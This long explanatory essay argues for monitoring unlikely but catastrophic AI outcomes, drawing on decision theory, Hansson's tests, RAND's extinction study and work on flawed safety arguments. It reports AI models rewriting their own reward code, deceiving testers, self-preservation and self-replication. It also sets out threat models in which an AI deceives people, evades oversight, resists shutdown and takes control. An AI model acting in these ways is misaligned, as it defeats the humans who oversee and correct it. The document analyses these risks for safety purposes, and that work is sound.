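# The case for monitoring unlikely but catastrophic AI outcomes

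## What is the argument for monitoring unlikely AI outcomes?

The argument for monitoring unlikely AI outcomes is that even if advanced artificial intelligence is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, people should keep collecting evidence about whether one is becoming more likely. On this view, monitoring is worthwhile because the loss would be enormous and monitoring takes few resources by comparison.

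Versions of this reasoning predate today's AI systems. Under one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for the field, planning for AI risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". For *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Conn (2017) asked six researchers and philosophers about that principle. Bart Selman, a professor at Cornell, replied that he was "quite certain" the risk was not zero, and that part of the research community, though not all of it, should take it seriously. In *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, the Foundation for American Innovation (2022) urged the US standards agency to make such risks central to its voluntary guidance on AI, and cited the failure to prepare for COVID-19 as a lesson.

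### The outcomes in question

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, constrain or stop an AI system that is acting against their wishes. Extinction means the death of every human. Mass-casualty misuse means people deliberately using AI to kill on a very large scale, for example by getting its help with a biological or chemical weapon.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". The report reviews the science with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations. Misuse is a more immediate concern, and several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons.

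Evidence for one of these outcomes is not necessarily evidence for another. For example, people might lose control of a system and then regain it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone assessing autonomous AI has to explain how a system's abilities and permissions could lead to serious harm, why the system might misbehave, and why the safeguards might fail. Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction must also explain how humanity could end permanently despite its remaining chances of survival or recovery.

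### Risk, uncertainty and expected value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five common uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the cause of such an event, the event's probability, its probability multiplied by its severity, and the condition of deciding with known probabilities. Someone who calls AI extinction "a serious risk" may mean only that the event is possible and terrible, or may mean that its probability is high, and these two claims need very different evidence.

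Decision theorists call a choice a decision under risk when the probabilities are known, as with fair dice, and a decision under uncertainty when they are missing or only partly known. Nearly every real decision is made under uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses "deep uncertainty" for the more severe case where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes. AI catastrophe seems to involve all three problems.

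Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. One hazard in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing one person, and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing fifty. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so the first hazard is twice as bad by this measure. If the second hazard would kill eight billion people instead of fifty, its expected deaths would rise to 80,000 at the same probability. The argument for monitoring unlikely AI catastrophes rests on this arithmetic, though whether to trust it when probabilities are minute is disputed.

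### Monitoring, preparation and restriction

People who agree that a risk deserves attention can still want quite different things done about it.

Monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence about whether a feared outcome is becoming more likely, without yet restricting anything. Examples include testing whether new models can deceive their overseers and keeping a register of AI incidents.

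Preparation means getting ready to absorb the harm if it comes, which Bengio and colleagues call societal resilience. Their examples include stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to novel threats. None of these measures requires anyone to stop building AI.

Restriction limits what developers or users may do. A modest restriction would keep AI agents out of power grids and financial systems, but it would also prevent any good they might have done there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a sweeping one, arguing that avoiding extinction requires all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate on halting the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

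Monitoring and restriction overlap a little. A legal duty to test a model before release is mostly monitoring, but it also mildly restricts a developer who has to wait for the results.

### The argument in premises

Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A catastrophic AI outcome has a small but real probability.
2. The loss would be very large and perhaps irreversible.
3. Early signs may exist before the outcome arrives.
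4. Watching for them is cheap beside the loss.
5. A warning could change what people do.
6. So people should watch.

The claims about probability and early signs are empirical. The size of the loss is mainly a question of values, because it depends on how much weight a person gives to billions of deaths or to generations who would never be born. Whether anyone could undo the damage is a question of fact. The claim that monitoring is cheap involves both facts and values, because it compares a known budget with a loss whose size is partly a value judgement. The claim that a warning could change behaviour is about institutions.

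Each can fail separately. On probability, the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the habit of assigning dramatic claims a figure such as 1% without new evidence. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he points out that anyone can invent high-stakes scenarios, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. Most such claims deserve a minuscule probability, so a larger one needs an argument. He is criticizing claims about the far future, but the claim that an AI catastrophe has a small but real probability needs an argument too.

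In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and the ability of a system to copy itself without help. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. In one of the studies, experimenters trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to cheat at. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, the code that scored them, without being trained to do so. This happened in fewer than one case in a hundred, under artificial conditions, but further training did not eliminate it. The behavior is at least a candidate for an early sign of loss of control, and researchers can measure whether it becomes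 more frequent.

The institutional premise may be the weakest. Economists and decision theorists define the value of information as the expected gain from learning something before deciding, and it is zero if no finding could change the decision. If every leading company would continue whatever the tests showed, monitoring would protect nobody unless a government or the public acted on the results. This scenario is plausible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the companies as stuck in a collective action problem, and reports that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. A company in that position has little reason to stop alone, even after a warning.

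Governments face a different problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Much of the appeal of monitoring is that it could provide that data sooner.

### Chappell's version

In January 2026, the philosopher Richard Chappell published a deliberately minimal version of the argument, aimed at colleagues who dismiss AI risk outright. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell, 2026) starts from the claim that superintelligence is only a matter of time, and that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of its arrival within five years, let alone ten. Chappell argues that the stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. Even on slower timelines, he adds, people might gradually lose their influence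 over the world. He holds that credible near-term risks of human disempowerment or extinction should not be neglected, and that a 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive "easily qualifies". He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent further investigation and precautionary measures.

The 1% in this argument is the probability that the technology arrives. The probability of catastrophe is that 1% multiplied by the chance that things then go wrong, which Chappell does not specify. If that chance were one in ten, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.1%.

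Chappell would probably not mind the smaller number. In an earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, he guesses that the risk of existential catastrophe of any kind this century is about 1%, though he admits that such figures are "basically made-up numbers". He argues that society should put some resources into investigating and reducing the danger unless a person can put the chance of disaster below roughly one in a million. Similarly, he trusts that any given nuclear reactor has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophic failure in his lifetime, but he still wants it to have safety engineers. He also rejects spending nearly all the world's resources on the problem.

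Unlike the six steps above, Chappell's argument has no premise about early signs or about whether a warning would change anything. Its conclusion also includes both investigation and "precautionary measures" without specifying the measures, and a footnote leaves the form of the response for later discussion. These omissions are reasonable in an essay meant only to show that the subject is worth discussing, but they are also the basis for the best objection from the essay's readers.

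### A real risk may still be a poor use of effort

A commenter, fergusq, disputed the probability, arguing that the chance of superintelligence in an average decade is far below 1% and that language models cannot work out what they are unable to do and then learn it efficiently. Chappell replied that this is not an average decade, because progress has been surprising and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously.

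The stronger part of fergusq's case does not depend on the 1% figure, as fergusq later said while granting it for the sake of argument. It relies on a framework popular among effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. They use it to judge how important, neglected and tractable a problem is. fergusq argued that AI risk is not neglected, since major companies, many organisations and some governments already take it seriously. fergusq also argued that it is not tractable, because nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist, and legislators cannot tell what to regulate, short of banning AI research altogether. Chappell replied that he did not know enough about AI safety research to comment.

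Nate Soares, who then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and considered the dangers enormous, agreed with the sceptics on this point. He told Conn in 2017 that attention should be proportional to "the expected usefulness of the attention" and not to the size of the risk. A large danger that nobody can do much about may deserve less effort than a small one that people can fix.

The neglectedness half of this objection does little to weaken the case for monitoring. The framework ranks where the next hour or dollar should go, so if companies and governments are already monitoring, that is a reason against adding more monitoring but not a reason to stop what already exists. Another commenter on the essay put the risk of extinction over ten years at one in ten million and still agreed that there should be some investigation and precaution, but without the urgency.

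The tractability objection is harder to answer. It applies less to monitoring than to safety research, because researchers can measure whether existing models are getting better at deceiving their testers without having a superintelligence to study. But such measurements help only if they are relevant to the feared outcome and somebody can act on them. The objection therefore casts doubt on the premises that the outcome would have early signs and that institutions could respond to them, both of which are missing from Chappell's version of the argument.

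### Why restriction needs a further argument

The six steps support monitoring. They do not by themselves support a pause, a ban or a licence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a simple rule that makes the difference visible. Someone deciding whether to act as if a danger exists can make two mistakes: a false alarm, which is acting when there is no danger, or a miss, which is failing to act when there is one. In an expected-value framework, the person should act when

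probability of a miss × loss from a miss > probability of a false alarm × loss from a false alarm.

A false alarm that leads to monitoring wastes salaries, computing time and some attention, while one that leads to a worldwide halt loses whatever medicine, science and income the halted systems would have produced. These losses can differ by many orders of magnitude even when the danger is the same. A halt may still be justified, but whoever proposes one has to show that it would work, that its benefits would exceed the losses, and that a milder response would not be enough.

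*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods for analysing AI risk, considers what happens when a regulator or insurer dramatically overestimates a catastrophe. It calls a catastrophe a "red line event" if its expected value would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI, and it takes no position on whether the people who warn of such events are right. An overestimate also wastes money when the response is monitoring, but monitoring can produce evidence that corrects the estimate, whereas a ban may prevent anyone from building the systems that would have shown the fear to be exaggerated. This counts against restriction only if the fear is in fact exaggerated, because if it is accurate, those systems should not be built.

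### The dispute over "unlikely"

Many researchers would reject the word "unlikely". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* collects several of their estimates. In a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, spoke that year of a 20% probability of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. For people with estimates this high, the argument for monitoring is sound, but monitoring alone is far too weak a response, as better gauges would be to a one-in-five chance of a reactor meltdown.

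However, Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider catastrophic loss of control implausible, either because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. The second reason cannot count against monitoring, since it assumes that somebody is doing it.

Uuk and colleagues decline to call the outcome likely or unlikely. They say the models in their 19 studies, which date from mid-2025 at the latest, are a generation behind the frontier. They ask policymakers to treat the assessment as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling".

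## What does it show that an outcome "cannot be ruled out"?

People who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is may still agree that it "cannot be ruled out". They may not be agreeing about very much, because the phrase has at least four meanings:

1. The outcome is logically possible, so a description of it contains no contradiction. A talking teapot is possible in this sense and a married bachelor is not.
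2. The outcome is consistent with known science. No established law forbids it, although nobody may have any idea how it could come about.
3. The evidence gathered so far does not exclude it. Somebody has looked for a decisive reason why it could not happen and has not found one.
4. The outcome is probable enough to act on. The developers who added safeguards because they could not rule out misuse were using the phrase this way.

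Each meaning is more demanding than the one before, and misunderstandings arise when an audience takes a speaker to have established a stronger meaning than they have. A doctor who cannot rule out a brain tumour after hearing about a headache means only that a short examination is not enough to exclude one, but the patient may hear a diagnosis.

Whether it is true that an outcome "cannot be ruled out" also depends on who is speaking. *An exposition of possibility and probability* (2022) treats possibility as a judgement that a person makes from what they know. A mechanic who has just drained a car's fuel tank can rule out that the car will start, while a passer-by cannot, and neither is mistaken. Likewise, a person who knows very little about AI can truthfully say that many outcomes cannot be ruled out.

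The same paper defines an event as possible if it contains at least one possible outcome. "AI causes human extinction" is a very broad event, since it contains every route by which AI could kill everyone. Ruling it out means showing that every route is impossible, including those nobody has thought of. The claim that it "cannot be ruled out" is therefore easy to defend but rather uninformative.

### Cromwell's rule

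Statisticians have a principled reason to rule out almost nothing. Under Cromwell's rule, a person should give a probability of zero only to contradictions, such as 2 + 2 equalling 5, and a probability of one only to logical truths. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

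The reason for the rule lies in Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in:

probability after the evidence = probability before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence overall)

If someone gives a claim a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. Lindley's example was the claim that the Moon is made of green cheese. He suggested giving it a probability of perhaps one in a million, because someone who gave it zero would stay unconvinced even if astronauts brought some of the cheese home. Suppose such samples are a million times more likely to turn up if the Moon is cheese than if it is rock. Finding them should lead someone who started at one in a million to think the claim about as likely as not.

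So the rule only keeps people able to learn. A probability of one in a trillion trillion satisfies it, as does one in ten. The rule also needs an exception for continuous quantities. A dart will land somewhere on a board but has zero probability of landing on any exact point, and *An exposition of possibility and probability* finds no logical inconsistency in calling each such point impossible and the whole board possible. But extinction is more like a region of the board than a point, so the exception does not justify giving it a probability of zero.

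If very few outcomes should be assigned a probability of zero, then almost any outcome "cannot be ruled out", including an AI that kills everyone, an AI that saves everyone, and a chess tournament that sets off a nuclear war. Because the phrase is true of all three, it gives no reason to worry about one more than another.

### Hansson's mere possibility arguments

*Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) examines what people can argue about nanotechnology when they know only that certain outcomes are possible. The technology's critics feared self-replicating machines that might replace humanity, while its enthusiasts expected cures for major diseases. Nobody knew whether any of these devices was feasible, so the usual methods of risk analysis, developed for things like accidental explosions and carcinogenic chemicals, were of little use. Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, noticed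 that each camp saw how uncertain the other's predictions were but played down the uncertainty in its own.

He used the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that draws a conclusion from the bare fact that a choice may lead to some result. The negative version runs:

- A can lead to B.
- B should not happen.
- So A should not happen.

In the positive version B is desirable, and the conclusion is that A should happen.

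Hansson does not think such arguments are always bad. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it might be loaded. He should put it down, even though there is no reason to think it is loaded. Now suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because the devices might be toxic after many years of use. This argument is much less persuasive, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

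The main problem is that anyone can produce an unlimited number of arguments of this kind. Almost any action could cause a social conflict that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson calls this unspecific or background uncertainty, and would leave it out of most decisions unless there is some reason to find it more credible for one option than another.

One solution is to replace the possibility with a probability. In a dialogue that Hansson invents, one person warns another that cigarettes can kill. The smoker replies that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk, and nobody can give up everything. The first person answers that scientists have shown that smoking kills about half of smokers prematurely. This answer works because it gives a probability instead of relying on "can". For cases where nobody has such a figure, Hansson proposes two tests to keep people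 from considering only the possibilities that somebody has already raised, or from selecting the ones that suit a view they already hold.

### The test of alternative effects

A mere possibility argument fails this test if the same action could also have an opposite effect that matters at least as much, and either that effect is at least as plausible as the original one or nobody can tell which is more plausible. For example, brain implants might let somebody control another person's behaviour, but they might also let disabled people move again.

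The mere possibility that AI could cause extinction is not a sufficient reason not to develop it, because AI could also prevent extinction, perhaps by finding a cure for a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone. The stakes are the same in both cases, and if we know only that both are possible, we can't say which is more plausible.

The claim that slowing AI could keep a cure that would prevent extinction from being found fails in the same way, because slowing AI could also prevent an extinction that AI would have caused. An argument for slowing AI that rests on this second possibility fails too, because slowing AI could delay or prevent that cure.

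This shows neither that developing AI is right nor that slowing it is. Hansson notes in a footnote that when the two effects are equally urgent, the counterargument cancels the original conclusion without establishing the reverse. An advocate who mentions only one of the two possibilities is choosing the one that suits their case.

To break the tie, someone has to show that one effect is more plausible than the other. A supporter of slowing down could present evidence that models deceive the people testing them. An opponent could point to a drug that AI found after other methods had failed. Hansson's test is good at making people argue from evidence like this.

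### The test of alternative causes

An argument fails the second test if an equally bad result is just as plausible without the action. Hansson's example is the fear of a "nano divide" between people who have nanotechnology and people who do not. Any useful new technology could create such a gap, so the fear is not a reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular. The test also applies to hopes. Some enthusiasts argued that nanotechnology could provide cheap desalination, but biotechnology might provide it first. Hansson says that without a credible outline of how the technology would work, this hope may support research in general but not nanotechnology over other technologies.

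The claim that AI could cause extinction does better on Hansson's test when it is more specific. "AI could upset international relations and start a war that kills everyone" does badly, because many other things could start that war. "People could lose control of an AI system that then kills them" does better, because it cannot happen without AI. Even this version could still fail, because Hansson allows a comparison with a different disaster of the same gravity. The danger from pandemics and nuclear war in a world without advanced AI might be as great as the danger from all sources in a world with it. Passing the test therefore requires an argument that AI raises the total danger, not just that it adds a new one.

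The claim about the lost cure is harder to defend here because it closely resembles the one about desalination. Ordinary medical research might find the cure, or a narrower AI system might, or a slowed AI industry might find it a few years later. The claim holds only if a pandemic arrives during the delay and every other method fails. That could happen, but an advocate would have to explain why it is more likely than the alternatives.

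The tests eliminate weak arguments but don't rank those that remain. Hansson calls the tests only a first beginning, and refers to his earlier list of features that make a danger serious even when nobody can put a probability on it. These features include novelty, the absence of limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems in balance. Human extinction through AI would have at least the first two.

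### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, tries to go beyond the bare possibility of extinction. Vermeer (2025) describes their approach in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an essay for Scientific American. The three, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, doubted that forecasters' estimates of the risk, often between 0 and 10% by 2100, were much use to policymakers. They instead tried to work out in detail how AI could cause human extinction.

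The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute this, but failing to find one would not prove that people are safe, since the search could cover only what the team thought of. The team asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

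Extinction is a demanding standard. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) explains in *Extinction of the human species* that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand the threat or respond to it adequately. He adds that some potential catastrophes are large enough to meet these conditions.

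The RAND team examined three routes.

A government might give AI a part in nuclear decisions, or an AI might trick officials into launching nuclear weapons or take over the weapons without permission. Vermeer writes that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that there is "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

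*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which is about what very fast AI-driven progress might bring, considers a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely with existing arsenals but much more likely with arsenals orders of magnitude larger. Growth on that scale has a precedent, since the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s.

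A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce eight billion people to 4,000, a pathogen would have to kill all but one person in two million. The team nevertheless decided that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them afterwards. The team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

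Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale. The team thinks ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. The report, as quoted by The Sociable, calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

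These results use "cannot be ruled out" in different senses. For pathogens, the team looked for a decisive obstacle and found none, which describes the evidence so far but gives no probability. For geoengineering, they had a positive argument that the physics would suffice, but wrote that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in bringing the outcome about. The geoengineering case therefore comes close to failing Hansson's test of alternative causes, because if a determined group could manufacture the gases without AI, the danger is mainly a reason to monitor chemical plants rather than AI.

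The team also left the question open because the routes could be combined. A pathogen would not have to reach every community if nuclear strikes then hit the places where survivors had gathered. Even a population that could survive on its own would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### The four capabilities and what RAND recommends

According to Vermeer, an AI would need all of the following, and would fail if it lacked any one:

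- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

The last requirement is hard to meet because killing most of humanity would also kill the people who run the power stations. According to the report, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" before AI could kill the remaining people.

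This list is the most useful part of the study for monitoring because it turns a vague fear into indicators, observable changes that would make the outcome more or less likely. People can check how many physical systems AI controls and whether robots can maintain a data centre. An objective is much harder to observe. Vermeer reports that developers are already building more autonomous systems and have seen a capacity for scheming and deception in some. He thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He also says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, by which he means that the AI would have to aim at extinction, even if nobody intended to build such an AI.

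He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving surveillance for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. The first three would help whether the threat came from an AI, a government or a terrorist group, so they are worth considering even for someone who finds the AI scenarios far-fetched. He argues similarly that safety research would also reduce lesser but more certain harms.

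Vermeer rejects shutting AI down, which he says would make sense only if people did not care much about its benefits. His reasoning is an informal version of Hansson's test of alternative effects. It rebuts an argument for a shutdown that rests only on the possibility of catastrophe, but not one backed by good evidence that catastrophe is likelier than the benefits.

### The objection from loss of control

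Critics of the RAND report say it examines how an AI could kill everyone while society resists, when the more important question is whether an AI could take control first.

Conquerors seldom need to kill most of a population. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. If an AI could gain similar control over a population, by force or by manipulating and paying people, it would not need to kill them quickly. It could use any method, take any length of time, and even order some of them to kill the others.

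This weakens several of RAND's obstacles. Isolated communities are a serious problem for an AI whose power supply is about to fail, but much less of one for an AI that governs the planet and can search for a century. Secrecy is necessary only while people can still intervene. People could maintain the machines until robots took over the work. The critics also see no reason why an AI far more capable than people would limit itself to the three methods that a small team at RAND considered. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses others, including armed drones the size of a large beetle and self-replicating machines with no natural predators.

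In RAND's defence, it chose to study the means of extinction, and it would be odd to fault it for not writing about political control. It is also close to a truism that an AI in permanent control of the world could kill everyone. One would still have to show how the AI would get that control, and Rotterdam does not help much there, since the attackers already had an air force.

However, control may not require a sudden takeover. Alvin Moon, who co-wrote the RAND report, later studied how people might lose their influence gradually. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) warn that no single change along the way looks catastrophic. They recommend tracking over time how many of the people or systems whose agreement decides an issue are still human, and checking whether an organisation could return to human decision-making if it had to.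 *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a similar path, in which people transfer authority to AI, gradually lose influence, and eventually have no realistic way to regain it. The AI does not have to be hostile at any stage, whereas RAND's scenarios require somebody or something to want humanity dead.

The critics are therefore right about the limits of RAND's result. It shows that direct extermination by three known methods would be extremely difficult, but it does not set an upper limit on the probability of extinction through loss of control. The critics' objection does not show that this probability is high, either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading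 oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted on their own in ways that resemble the rogue systems people fear.

### What has to be added

The fact that an AI catastrophe cannot be ruled out does not by itself justify even monitoring for it. Monitoring takes few resources, but the number of possible catastrophes is unlimited, and nobody can watch for all of them. Monitoring could also conceivably cause the disaster, for instance if a leaked test result showed an attacker what a model could do. If bare possibilities are all that count, that possibility cancels the case for monitoring, just as the possible loss of a cure cancels the case for a halt. The size of the loss does not change this, because an equally large loss can be imagined on the other side. Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of infinite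 reward justifies believing in God, has the same problem.

The first thing to add is a description of the mechanism, because without one nobody knows what to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a sequence in which a hazardous use or failure of AI has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a catastrophe follows, and humanity does not recover. The paper stresses that each transition needs its own argument. For example, a high exam score may show that a system is capable, but it is not evidence that people would fail to stop it or that nobody would survive.

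One objection to demanding a mechanism is that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this point and argues that people should take seriously the many leading experts, a good number of them independent of industry, who have compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The objection counts heavily against anyone who treats a failure of imagination as proof of safety. Still, a monitoring programme has to look for something. A rough description, such as "systems are getting better at evading oversight while people give them more authority", is enough to begin with, and it does not have to specify how humanity would die out.

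Next comes some evidence for the steps. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that researchers have found warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, although there is no consensus about which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. These findings are evidence for the early steps but provide little for the later ones. They are enough to justify monitoring, because people who waited for evidence of every step would start monitoring at about the time they should be doing something much stronger.

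The last addition is an asymmetry between the possible effects, which Hansson's pistol example illustrates. People know how a loaded pistol kills, and the visitor gives up only a moment's amusement by putting it down. He could imagine that firing the gun would save his life, but he has no reason to believe it. Halting AI is different because a false alarm would sacrifice a lot, so the two sides have to compare probabilities. Monitoring is much more like putting the pistol down, because researchers can test whether a model deceives its overseers while others use it to look for a cure.

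## Can argument or testing show that the probability is negligible?

A catastrophe doesn't need monitoring if its probability is negligible, meaning so small that it is reasonable to ignore even at these stakes. Someone might try to show that the probability is negligible with a theoretical argument, as physicists have done for particle colliders, or by running an AI system many times to see whether anything goes wrong.

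### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose experts publish a report which concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*, this is the probability only if the experts' argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. X can happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so

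P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given". The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

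P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would still be about one in a million if the experts had put the probability at one in a trillion or concluded that the catastrophe was impossible.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Serious mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4–8 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

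An estimate can generally be too high as easily as too low, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it can be too low by far more. Correcting for possible error could therefore raise it many times over, while the same correction would hardly matter for a risk of 10%.

### The collider case

Some people feared that particle colliders might produce black holes that could swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into more strangelets. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon and elsewhere for a very long time, many at much higher energies, and the Moon has survived.

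In 1999, Dar, De Rujula and colleagues used a version of this argument to put the risk from strangelets at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

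The collider had been running for five years before anyone found a flaw in the argument. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out not to matter.

Physicists made a stronger case that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was safe, because each of their arguments gives some reassurance even if the one before it is wrong. Giddings and Mangano argued in 2008 that any black holes the collider made would evaporate at once. If black holes were stable instead, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly for those from the collider to be dangerous while those from cosmic rays were harmless, and current physics suggests they could not. Even if they could, black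 holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. A number that small adds almost nothing to the total in the formula. The total depends almost entirely on how likely the arguments are to be wrong and how likely a catastrophe would be if they were.

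Ord and colleagues worked out what people would have to believe to accept the risk. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, the probability of disaster has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even on the generous assumption that the safety case has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the last word.

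### The number nobody knows

The weakness of this method is that P(X | not A) is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues call it the hardest term to estimate. If Giddings and Mangano had made a mistake, they would have failed to prove the collider safe, but it would not necessarily be dangerous. Someone who put the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a million would get a total probability of one in ten billion, or less than one expected death, and could conclude that the machine was safe enough to switch on. The formula gives no way to tell whether that estimate or a higher one is right.

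*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes a lottery in which a simple calculation shows that Bob is very unlikely to win. The calculation could be wrong because somebody has rigged the draw, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so the possibility of rigging does not raise his chances. Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning to answer the worry that their method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. As in Hansson's test of alternative effects, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world.

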